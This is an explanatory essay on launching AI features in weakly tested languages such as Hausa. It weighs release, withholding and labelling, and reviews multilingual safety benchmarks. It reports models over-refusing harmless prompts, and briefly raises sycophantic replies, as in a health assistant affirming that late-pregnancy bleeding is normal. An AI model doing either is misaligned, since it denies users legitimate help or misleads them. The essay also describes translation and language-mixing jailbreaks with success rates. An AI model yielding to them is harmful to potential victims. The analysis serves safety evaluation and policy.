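# Should AI Features Launch in Languages Where They Are Less Safe? Safety Thresholds by Language and Who Bears the Remaining Risk

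## Releasing, withholding or labelling a feature in a language

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, answer in far more languages than their developers have checked. Developers do most of their safety work in English and a handful of other languages. When a system is less safe in another language, the developer has to decide whether to let people use it in that language anyway, and someone has to bear any resulting harm. The safety gap is the difference between a system's measured safety in English and in another language on comparable requests.

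Suppose a pregnant woman in Kano, in northern Nigeria, writes to a health assistant in Hausa and it replies in Hausa. The company has tested the assistant thoroughly in English but doesn't know whether its Hausa answers are as sound. Similar services exist. Vanguard's *Kano gets AI maternal health push* (2026) covers the launch of PROMPTS, a text-message service in Hausa and English for pregnant women and new mothers. TechCabal's *AISHA is teaching WhatsApp to speak Nigerian* describes an assistant that takes spoken health questions in English, Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. Neither article reports a safety problem in Hausa.

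Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, asked a freely downloadable OpenAI model in Hausa about a common insecticide and a common rat poison. The model treated both as fit for human consumption. In the published replies, it mistook the insecticide's name for moringa leaves and the rat poison's for a kind of locust. In a quick survey of 61 people, 98% knew the substances were toxic. The researcher was looking for faults in one fairly small model, and no health service was running on it. Still, the model answered confidently in Hausa, and almost any local adult would have caught the mistake.

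Hausa has over 100 million speakers according to Inuwa-Dutse, and more than 200 million according to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). It is still a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training and testing. So are Swahili and Burmese, which CEPA, a policy think tank, gives as examples. The amount of text available depends much less on how many people speak a language than on which communities had computers, money and institutions early on.

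### Why a model speaks languages its safeguards do not cover

A model first learns from a large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the web. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that web collections supposedly in a single language often contain others. A model can therefore pick up languages that nobody set out to teach it. Developers sometimes also include many languages deliberately. According to Meta's description of its Llama 4 models, reproduced on NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct* page, pretraining included 200 languages, but only 12 are supported. A supported language is one that the developer says it has tested and stands behind.

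After pretraining, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the behaviour they want, including refusing dangerous requests. This stage uses far fewer languages than pretraining. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, safety training rarely takes place outside English, and when it does, it covers a few languages with plenty of data.

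Refusal learned in English may not carry over to other languages by itself. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of it does inside several open models. The researchers averaged a model's internal state after harmful English prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. This difference, *r*, is the direction in which the internal state shifts when the model registers an English request as harmful. They then computed the same difference for another language, *d*, and calculated how much of *r* it contains as a percentage, using (*r*·*d*)/(*r*·*r*). The result was under 10% for most pairings of a model with Hausa, Twi, Amharic or Swahili. With literally translated Hausa prompts, it was about 1% in one model and slightly below zero in two others. The one clear exception was Swahili in a Llama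 model, at 27%. The study measured internal signals and did not count bad answers, and its models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It does show how a model can handle a language while its internal signals in that language carry little trace of its refusal training.

The gap is also not inevitable. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of them failed most often in English.

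The discussion so far concerns models alone, but people use them as part of larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* makes the same distinction, under which a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. One common component is a filter, a separate program that checks inputs and outputs and blocks harmful content.

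Filters also have language limits. Microsoft trained and tested its Content Safety filter in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Its product page says the filter can work in other languages, but "the quality might vary", and customers should do their own testing. A Hausa health assistant could therefore pair a model that refuses unreliably in Hausa with a filter that also works poorly in Hausa. When harmful content gets through, it's often unclear whether the model or the filter failed, so the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately. A product can also be safer than its model, since one that only sends messages a midwife has approved may be safe even if the model scores very poorly in Hausa.

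### The choices

A developer that finds a gap can release the feature in that language, withhold it, or release it with a label.

Releasing a feature means people can use it in Hausa on the same terms as in English. A developer may do this on purpose, by testing Hausa and adding it to the supported list, or by default, if it doesn't stop the model from answering in Hausa. Release by default is common. Peppin and colleagues note that Mistral claims to support only a handful of languages, yet multilingual users rely heavily on its models.

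Withholding a feature in Hausa takes more than leaving Hausa off a list, because the chatbot may still reply in it. The product has to detect the language and decline, or refer the person elsewhere. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download can't withhold a language. It can only advise against using it, as Meta does when it places languages beyond the 12 it supports out of scope. The value of withholding also depends on what people use instead. The woman in Kano might ask a nurse, but she might also struggle through the English version or ask a different chatbot with no meaningful safeguards.

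A label is a notice that a feature is untested in a language or falls below the safety threshold there. Its effect depends on who reads it. Microsoft addresses its caution about other languages to the businesses that build on its filter, so a patient typing into one of their products may never see it.

Combining these options often makes more sense than choosing only one. One combination is to release the feature without its riskiest functions. The Hausa assistant could give clinic opening hours and check-up reminders, and pass every question about doses or bleeding to a person. But users do not sort their questions by risk, so the product has to detect dangerous questions in a language it handles poorly.

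Another option is to start with a small group. PROMPTS began in Kano with a target of 25,000 mothers, after reaching more than 3.8 million in Kenya, and the two organisations behind it said they would refine it with feedback from mothers and health workers. Vanguard does not present this as a language safeguard, but a limited start can serve as one if someone reads the Hausa conversations and has the authority to stop the service. A small group also limits what the developer can learn, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges may not appear.

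The product can also translate the Hausa question into English, where the model and the filters work best, and translate the answer back into Hausa. One of the 50 studies reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) gives this approach some support. It found that translating text into English before checking it for toxicity beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages, but detecting toxic text is a narrower job than giving sound medical advice. Machine translation can also soften harmful meaning, which the team that built the Hausa training set had to restore by hand. The Hausa name of the rat poison, *Shinkafar Bera*, means roughly "rat's rice", so a literal translation would give the English filter a question about rice instead of poison.

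### A fixed minimum or a distance from English

Somebody still has to decide when a feature is safe enough to launch in a given language. A safety floor is a fixed minimum level of safety that the feature must reach in that language before launch, regardless of its score in English. A parity rule allows launch only if the feature's safety in that language is within a set distance of its safety in English.

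Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant handles 99% of test requests safely in English and 96% in Hausa. The Hausa version could launch under a safety floor of 95%, but not under a parity rule that allows a gap of at most two points between the languages. If the assistant instead scored 92% in English and 91% in Hausa, the Hausa version would satisfy the parity rule, but both versions would fall below the floor.

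The two rules also respond differently when safety improves in only one language. Suppose the developer raises English from 97% to 99% while Hausa stays at 96%. Under the parity rule, Hausa goes from allowed to blocked, even though the feature is as safe for Hausa speakers as it was before. The unit used to measure the gap matters too. The difference between 99% and 96% is three percentage points, but it also means four times as many unsafe answers, four in a hundred instead of one.

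Existing guidance favours the floor, at least in its wording. NIST, the US standards agency, asks in its AI Risk Management Framework that a system's remaining risk not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which is an absolute test. The Frontier Model Forum proposes tiers of language coverage in which low-resource languages would get a "minimum safety floor", but it does not specify a number. Its brief concerns weapons and cyberattacks, so it offers little guidance on a maternity service.

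### Three failures inside one score

Both rules assume that safety is one number, when a typical score mixes at least three different failures.

An assistant may harm an ordinary user, such as someone who believes the answer about the insecticide, even though nobody in the exchange intends harm. It may also help someone who does intend harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it is trained to refuse, and translating a forbidden request into a low-resource language is a well-known way to do this. The attacker does not need to speak Hausa, because machine translation is enough, and the victim may live anywhere. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the assistant declines a harmless request, such as a mother's reasonable question about fever.

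The Hausa training study by Lemofouet and colleagues shows how badly a single score can mislead. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts it was given, which would be a perfect safety score. But 96% of the refusals were in such poor Hausa that the grader rated them low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. It seems to have been safe largely because it worked so poorly in Hausa. On 200 harmless prompts, it scored about 26% for helpfulness.

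The team then trained the model on 3,000 hand-corrected Hausa examples. Its refusals became more fluent, and it now wrongly refused 40.5% of the harmless prompts. Adding 7,000 rougher, machine-translated examples reduced wrongful refusals to 24.5%. A further training step, which rewards the better of two answers, cut them to 11%, but the quality of the Hausa collapsed again. All five versions refused 100% of the harmful prompts, so a launch rule based only on refusals of harmful prompts would have passed all five. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) did the scoring, so the exact figures for Hausa warrant some caution.

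A language with weaker protection often doesn't get fewer pointless refusals in return. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large open models with copies that lacked the refusal mechanism, in English and five other languages. In most cases, the other languages gained less protection from safety training than English did and lost more helpfulness. Some of the loss came from refusals and some from thinner, less usable answers, which a count of refusals misses.

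The choice between releasing, withholding and labelling a feature depends on the type of failure. A label may make an ordinary user more careful, but it does nothing to stop a person who means harm and may even show them which language to try. Withholding Hausa from a health app protects its Hausa-speaking users from bad advice, but does little to prevent misuse if the same model answers in Hausa elsewhere. Withholding a language also amounts to refusing every harmless question users would ask in it.

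### Who carries what is left

Every option leaves some residual risk, which is the harm still expected once all the safeguards are in place. NIST asks organisations to document this risk for the businesses that acquire an AI system and for its end users, and lists four ways to respond to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Better training in Hausa mitigates the risk, while withholding the feature avoids it, at least for the developer. Labelling the feature mostly transfers the risk. Releasing it as it is means accepting the risk, though the company that accepts it is rarely the one harmed.

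More parties are involved than the two NIST names. The developer makes the model. The deployer builds it into a product or service, and several organisations may share that work. In Kano, for example, Jacaranda Health develops the PROMPTS platform and oversees its AI, while eHealth Africa adapts it and runs it locally. Then there are the users, and third parties who never use the product but can be harmed by it, such as a newborn whose mother follows bad advice or the target of someone's misuse. Finally, public services deal with the resulting harm.

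The parties differ in what they can do about the risk. The developer can retrain the model but may employ nobody who reads Hausa. A local deployer has staff who read it but usually can't change the model. Telling deployers to "do your own testing" may give the job to organisations that don't have the means. Peppin and colleagues note that in parts of Africa, merely evaluating existing models strains research budgets. The user has only the answer on her phone, and she probably can't judge it reliably if she needed to ask. A public clinic in Kano has no say over which languages a developer supports, but it will have to treat a poisoned patient regardless of how the feature was labelled.

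## The arguments for and against a separate bar for each language

A developer that sets a separate bar for each language decides separately whether to launch in each one, so the same health assistant may be available in English but not in Hausa. People who favour releasing it in Hausa, withholding it or labelling it can all claim to be acting in Hausa speakers' interests. They disagree mainly about what those speakers would do without the assistant and whether English is the right comparison.

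### The case for access

The argument for release has three premises: the assistant, at its current level of safety, does Hausa speakers more good than harm; withholding it denies them that benefit; and some of them will instead ask a tool that is less safe. If all three are true, withholding the assistant to protect Hausa speakers leaves them worse off.

Vaccine policy offers a parallel. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The manufacturer withdrew it a year later, after researchers linked it to a bowel obstruction in about one vaccinated infant in 10,000. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, call this prudent for the US, where the virus killed 20 to 60 people a year. In Africa and Asia it killed about 500,000 children a year, and they argue that the failure to test the vaccine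 further and use it there may have led to millions of deaths. The bioethicist Charles Weijer, quoted in VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where 1 in 200 children died of the infection. A company that requires an AI feature to be as safe in Hausa as it is in English before launch could be making the same mistake, since a Hausa speaker in Kano may have fewer clinics and websites to choose from than an English speaker.

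The parallel is imperfect, though, because in 1999 nobody had shown how well RotaShield worked in the countries that needed it most. According to *WHO policy development processes for a new vaccine*, there was little evidence that the dose was effective in developing countries, and the trials in Africa and Asia that could have provided it stopped at about the time of the withdrawal. Later rotavirus vaccines did protect children less well in poorer countries, but Bhan and Green cite an estimate that even a vaccine with 50% efficacy would prevent about 44,000 deaths a year in India. Similarly, a developer that has tested its assistant only in English doesn't know how much harm or benefit it would bring to Hausa speakers.

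The common argument that a flawed tool is better than nothing does not hold where people use the tool in place of a better service. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, looked at an American emergency centre that lets people text 911 in 55 languages through machine translation. The city already provided a better service, human interpreters for voice calls, which callers used about 4,000 times in 2024. Yet one local news report said that people could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters".

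Defenders of release can answer that many places have no interpreter or nurse for the AI to displace. That is often true, but it has to be established for each place and use. The access argument therefore supports release only where someone has checked what people rely on now.

Some of the harm of leaving out a language has little to do with the quality of the answers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) treats the poor handling of marginalised languages as epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. It warns that billions of daily interactions can imply that some languages do not count. A product gives that impression when it has no Hausa option, but also when its Hausa option mistakes rat poison for a locust. Speakers may still prefer a poor version to none. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) generally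 found this preference in interviews about translation, but a clumsy translation is usually less dangerous than a wrong dose.

### The case for protection

The argument for withholding a feature is that Hausa speakers' safety matters as much as English speakers'. If a developer has measured a danger in Hausa that it would not expose English speakers to, it should not expose Hausa speakers to it either. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) add in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that the harm from such failures falls disproportionately on communities that are already marginalised.

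The premise about English is easy to attack because how much risk is acceptable depends partly on the benefit and the alternatives. A company might reject a 2% rate of dangerous answers in English because English speakers have plenty of better sources, but the same rate might be worth accepting where people have none. Bhan and Green borrow two tests from public health ethics for cases like this. Effectiveness requires evidence of a real benefit in that setting. Necessity requires that no other route to the same benefit would conflict less with duties such as doing no harm.

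Even with both tests, it is hard to say where to set the bar. In Mexico and Brazil, a later rotavirus vaccine caused one bowel obstruction in every 51,000 to 68,000 infants while preventing 80,000 hospitalisations and 1,300 deaths. Few people would hesitate to use that vaccine, but Bhan and Green admit that the numbers do not show how much worse the ratio could get before it became unacceptable.

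The necessity test also gives defenders of withholding a good reply. Nobody could simply remove RotaShield's risk, because nobody knew how it caused the obstruction, but developers can often shrink a language gap. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that changes about 3% of a model's parameters and improved safety in all ten languages they tested. Peppin and colleagues taught their multilingual Aya model when to refuse, and human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78% to 89%. When a fix is that accessible, a company can hardly justify launching without it by citing its users' lack of alternatives.

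This reply supports a short delay much better than an indefinite one. If the repair takes a month, Hausa speakers go without the service for a month and then get a safer version, but if nobody has scheduled the repair, they may go without it indefinitely.

### The case for informed choice

Labelling seems to respect both sides. Adults may take risks with their own health, but they can only choose a risk they know about, so the developer should release the feature and tell people what it knows about the risks.

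However, people may not read the label, may not understand it, or may have no alternative. Court and colleagues found that people texting the 911 service in another language got no notice that a machine was translating. They saw neither the translation nor the language the system had detected, and the dispatcher usually couldn't read the original. Two staff members of a local refugee organisation tried the service in their own languages. It was set up for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It could process Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most Nepali speakers in the area text almost entirely in Latin letters, and the Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. A notice that the service covers Arabic and Nepali would have been accurate but of little use to either tester.

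Even a clear label helps only someone who can act on it. Suppose the woman in Kano starts bleeding at night, reads that the assistant is "not tested in Hausa", and has no nurse to call. She now knows about the risk but has no more choice than before, and her child has not agreed to any risk.

Court and colleagues still want users informed. They accept that a wordy disclaimer could slow people down in an emergency and say that researchers should study this, but they expect disclosure to make the service more effective as well as more ethical. That seems plausible if the label contains an instruction, such as "write in Devanagari", "call if it is safe to speak" or "do not use this for doses", rather than a general warning like "quality may vary".

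A label addressed to the deployer has the same limits. The staff running the 911 tool had received no evaluation data from their supplier, which uses Microsoft's translation service, and they told the researchers that Microsoft does not give access to the underlying model. They could have done little to follow up a warning about untested languages.

### Equality, priority and levelling down

A parity rule rests on the idea that a safety gap between English and Hausa is objectionable as such. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two reasons for objecting to inequality. On the telic view, it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On the deontic view, inequality is objectionable only when it involves people acting unjustly.

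Parfit tests the difference between the telic and deontic views of equality by imagining two populations on opposite sides of an Atlantic that nobody has crossed. Half the world lives at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200, and the alternative is everyone at 140. People who prefer the alternative because it is more equal must hold the telic view, since neither population knows about the other and nobody has wronged anyone. The safety gap between languages fits the deontic view better, because a company decided which languages to train and test and so at least partly caused the gap.

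The telic view, that inequality is bad in itself, faces what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. If the view is true, it is in one way an improvement when the better off lose what they have, even if nobody gains. It would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even though this would do nothing for the blind. Many people find that impossible to believe.

A parity rule has the same flaw in practice. In the earlier example, with 99% in English, 96% in Hausa and a permitted gap of two points, the developer can satisfy the rule by letting English fall to 98%, which makes no Hausa speaker any safer. Few companies would do this deliberately, but holding back an improvement in English until Hausa caught up would have much the same effect.

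Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show that the methods researchers use to make software fair often equalise results between groups partly by worsening them for the group that was doing better, which is known as levelling down. In cancer detection, that means missing cancers the system would otherwise have found. They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

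Enforcing parity by withholding a language is even stranger, because it brings the remaining languages closer in safety by making access less equal. If Hausa misses the two-point limit and the developer switches it off, English speakers keep the feature while Hausa speakers go without. Anyone who cares about equality between people should object to that, unless the Hausa version did its users more harm than good.

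Progress can also make parity harder to reach. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The more capable systems were better at telling harmful from harmless messages in nine of the languages, but performance on Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters stayed close to chance, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Under a parity rule, this would count as a step backwards, even though most of the languages had gained.

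Egalitarians have answers to the objection. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Parfit himself says that it has considerable force but is not decisive, because it isn't absurd to think that equal misfortune is better in one way and worse overall. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the objection's appeal depends on assuming that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for someone. He thinks this assumption fails in cases unrelated to equality. Deserved punishment, for example, might make an outcome better without benefiting anybody. Parfit denies that the objection needs the assumption. The dispute is about whether equality has value of its own, and neither side gives a developer a good reason to make English less safe.

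Measuring and publishing the safety gap between languages may still be useful, because the gap shows where a company has spent too little. A rule that stops a company from launching in English until Hausa is ready also gives it a reason to spend more on Hausa. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the proper scope of equality depends on the ways in which inequality is bad. Applying this to a launch rule means identifying the harm the gap does, such as avoidable injury or stigma, and checking that the rule reduces it.

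Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, which holds that the reasons to benefit people are stronger the worse off they are, however well off others are. Parfit compares this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb and would find it just as hard if nobody stood below them. Similarly, an answer about fever, whether sound or dangerous, matters more to a woman without a clinic, whatever English speakers receive. The Priority View therefore favours releasing a feature when it helps the worst off and withholding it when it hurts them.

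Average benefit can hide which of the two is happening. Parfit imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted, one at a welfare level of 10 and the other at 80, and nobody knows which is which. One act would raise whoever is at 10 to 20. Another would raise whoever is at 80 to 91. Each man is equally likely to be at either level, so his expected gain is 5 from the first act and 5.5 from the second. The second act gives both men better prospects, but on the Priority View the first is right because it helps the person who needs it more. A Hausa release could resemble the second act. It might improve every user's prospects while mostly helping women who can check the answers with a nurse and harming some who can't.

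Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a minimum that every group must reach and call for better results for the groups below it. Applied to launches, this would be a safety floor for every language. The developer could still make English safer. The proposal also fits a view that Parfit says deontic egalitarians could hold, that people who are worse off have a claim to be made better off but no claim that others be made worse off.

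A floor works only if someone can measure whether a language reaches it. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a joint article from the UN Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute, calls for measurable thresholds for language support, but also reports that nobody can yet test most low-resource languages systematically for safety. A strict floor would exclude those languages because no test exists, even where nobody has found a danger. The protection argument doesn't justify excluding them, because it assumes the developer has measured a danger. Developers would have to use other evidence instead of a score, such as results from a small supervised launch.

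### Why misuse is different

The arguments so far are mostly based on the assumption that the danger falls on the person asking or someone in her care. That assumption does not hold for misuse, since anyone can machine-translate a dangerous request into Hausa and the victim may be anywhere.

Harm to users also adds up differently from misuse. Each language adds to the total harm to users according to how many people use it and how often the answers are bad. With misuse, the attacker picks the language, so the weakest one sets the level of protection for everybody. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 60% in Hausa, and Hausa makes up 1% of such requests. The average refusal rate is 98.6%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can write in Hausa and be refused only 60% of the time.

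Attackers can also mix languages. Banerjee and colleagues report earlier tests in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and about 69% of the time when the researchers mixed languages within the text.

Attackers can still use this route after Hausa is removed from the language menu, because they can type it anyway. A detector that blocks Hausa text stops some of them, but mixed-language text or unusual spelling may get past it, and it also blocks mothers asking about a child's fever. A model that refuses dangerous requests in any language it understands closes the route, as does a filter that catches them in any language.

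The bar for misuse should therefore apply to the model as a whole. Before the model launches anywhere, it should meet the same bar in every language it can read, whether or not that language is supported. If it fails in Hausa, that is a reason to withhold the model or the dangerous capability from everyone, including English speakers.

This has two complications. First, some misuse targets speakers of the language, such as scam messages in fluent Hausa, and the model's skill in Hausa is then part of the danger. Song and colleagues warn that the risks from scams and disinformation are disproportionately high in low-resource languages. Second, Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a system more sensitive, without enough data to tell harm from ordinary speech in a language, silences more of its speakers. Hausa speakers would then have questions refused in order to close a route that people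 elsewhere were using.

### A worked example

For harm to users, whether to release or withhold a feature depends heavily on what people would do without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that Hausa speakers have 100,000 health questions and the assistant would give a seriously unsafe answer to 2% of them.

In Case A, withholding the assistant sends 30% of the questions to a tool that is unsafe 3% of the time and 20% to one that is unsafe 6% of the time. That produces 900 plus 1,200 unsafe answers, or 2,100 in total. In Case B, only 10% and 5% of the questions go to the same two tools, which produces 300 plus 300, or 600 in total. The remaining questions go to no tool.

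| | Release | Withhold, Case A | Withhold, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a tool answers | 100,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Seriously unsafe answers | 2,000 | 2,100 | 600 |
| Safe answers | 98,000 | 47,900 | 14,400 |

In Case A, withholding the feature is worse on both counts, because it produces 100 more unsafe answers and 50,100 fewer safe ones. In Case B, withholding avoids 1,400 unsafe answers but loses 83,600 safe ones, or about 60 safe answers for each unsafe one avoided. Release is then better only if one unsafe answer does less harm than about 60 safe answers do good.

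More generally, let *r* be the unsafe rate of the released assistant, *s* the share of questions that would go elsewhere if it were withheld, and *u* the average unsafe rate there. Withholding reduces unsafe answers only if *s* × *u* is smaller than *r*. With *r* at 2% and *u* at about 4%, as here, that means fewer than about half the questions go elsewhere. A developer can estimate *r* by testing its own product, but to estimate *s* and *u* it has to find out what people in Kano use.

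Whether avoiding one dangerous answer justifies losing 60 safe ones depends on what the answers are about. Avoiding a fatal dose is worth losing 60 correct clinic opening times. But if some of the safe answers would get a bleeding woman to hospital in time, losing 60 of them could do serious harm.

Declining only the riskiest questions can improve the trade-off. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 questions concern doses or bleeding, and these account for 1,500 of the 2,000 unsafe answers. If the assistant declined only those 10,000, it would avoid 1,500 unsafe answers and lose 8,500 safe ones, fewer than six for each unsafe answer avoided. These figures hold only if the assistant can recognise such questions in Hausa, and they exclude the effect of people then asking another tool. The result would be much better still if a nurse answered the declined questions.

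A label can do badly by the same measure if it doesn't help users tell which answers are unsafe. Suppose it makes them ignore a quarter of all answers, regardless of safety. They ignore 500 unsafe answers and 24,500 safe ones, or 49 safe answers for each unsafe one, which is close to the ratio for withholding in Case B.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the decision. It treats questions that are never put to a tool as harmless, although a woman who asks nobody may stay at home when she should go to hospital. It also gives every unsafe answer the same weight, whoever receives it. If the people harmed are worse off than the people helped, and the developer counts harm to them double, the threshold in Case B drops from about 60 to about 30.

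Without a label, the people who receive the 2,000 unsafe answers also haven't consented to the risk. The 2,100 unsafe answers in Case A come from other companies' tools, and many people think a developer is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. On that view, the extra 100 unsafe answers may not count for much against withholding the feature, but the 50,100 lost safe answers still do.

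Finally, the calculation assumes that the unsafe rate stays at 2%, but the launch decision can change it. A release brings in Hausa conversations and complaints that the developer can learn from, if it employs someone to read them. Withholding the feature may push the developer to fix the problem, or let it forget about Hausa altogether. RotaShield's withdrawal did lead to better evidence. According to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story*, the makers of the next two vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to check for the bowel obstruction, and new vaccines reached the American market from 2006. But those companies could expect sales in rich countries, and a developer fixing its Hausa version may not have a similar incentive. The World Health Organization responded to the RotaShield episode by urging manufacturers to test future vaccines in industrialised and developing countries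 at the same time. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to test Hausa alongside English, before the English launch removes most of the commercial pressure to finish the Hausa version.

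## Safety tests across languages

Researchers compare a model's safety across languages by giving it the same requests in each language and counting the unsafe answers. Most of these tests use requests that the model should refuse, so they measure protection against misuse better than they measure the quality of advice given to, for example, a pregnant woman in Kano.

### The first tests, in 2023

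For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, submitted them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. They then classified each answer by hand as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with just under 1% of the requests in English and 79% across four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani).

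The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it got past GPT-4's safeguards in any of the four languages. That is the right measure for an attacker who can try all four, but the rate for a speaker of only one was lower, ranging from 16% in Guarani to 53% in Zulu. About two-thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request into English. In the eight better-resourced languages, the rate ranged from 0.6% in Italian, slightly below the English rate, to 13% in Bengali.

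In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test that researchers still use. It consists of 315 English requests, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. The team classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English requests, 4.3% of those in high-resource languages and 14.9% of those in low-resource ones. For GPT-4 the figures were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%. Both models were about three times as likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

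When the team added a well-known English jailbreak to each request, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other languages. The rate no longer depended much on how well-resourced a language was.

OpenAI has long since replaced the models in both studies, which date from June 2023. Their numbers are history and describe no current product.

### What newer models changed

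*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models and found that the gap between low- and high-resource languages had "largely closed" for the leading ones. The paper reports a gap within one percentage point for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8 points. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

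*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) also found that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, gave substantially more unsafe answers outside English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English requests and to 35 of 375 requests (9.3%) in five other languages. Software did the translation and grading in that test, so the exact rate is uncertain.

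A local organisation might choose a small open model because it can adapt the model to its own language, but the adaptation can make the model less safe. *Layer-wise Swapping* found that ordinary instruction training in a single language raised the unsafe rate further. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which harmless training data in a new language also weakened a model's safeguards. A team in Kano that improved a model's Hausa would therefore need to test the model's safety again, even if its training data were harmless.

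*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on 670 English prompts and on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both, so the test can no longer measure any gap between languages for these models. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full set. The full set includes the English prompts, so the drop in the other three languages was larger. If English makes up a quarter of the set, as the prompt counts imply, the average in those languages was about 0.49.

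Differences between models were much larger than differences between languages. Mistral Large scored 0.20 in English and 0.17 on the full set, so it could pass a parity rule while falling below almost any safety floor.

### Twelve Indian languages

MultiJail translates requests that English speakers wrote. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) instead based its prompts on South Asian forums, news and political arguments. Researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, elections and quack remedies, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages with over 1.2 billion speakers in total. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Ten models responded to all 6,000 translated prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

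All 12 language versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time, but exact agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard. Even if each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The measure also counts a refusal in Odia and an explanation in Hindi as a disagreement, even when both are harmless. By a looser measure, whether a majority of languages agreed on a harmful prompt, agreement was 63.3%.

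The labels themselves are more useful for a launch decision. About half of the answers were safe, 18.7% were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and the rest were ambiguous. Unsafe rates varied widely between models. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.6%, compared with 45.5% for Mistral-7B and 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B. Without those last two, which are small and old, the average unsafe rate falls to about 11.5%.

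Mistral-7B was also one of the most restrictive models. It refused 35% of all prompts, and in Punjabi it refused 61.6% of the harmless ones. Its users got both unsafe answers and pointless refusals, so the refusals can't be defended as a trade-off for safety. Across all models and languages, the models refused between 4% and 9% of the harmless prompts.

Prompts in Hindi and Marathi drew more safe answers than prompts in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where refusals and ambiguous answers were more common. This fits the usual expectation that answers are safer in better-resourced languages. But all 60,000 answers were to prompts in Indian languages, so the overall rates allow comparison among these languages but not with English.

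### Agreeing with the user

A model can also fail users through sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes whether or not it is true. If a woman tells a health assistant that heavy bleeding in late pregnancy is normal, a sycophantic reply could keep her from seeking care.

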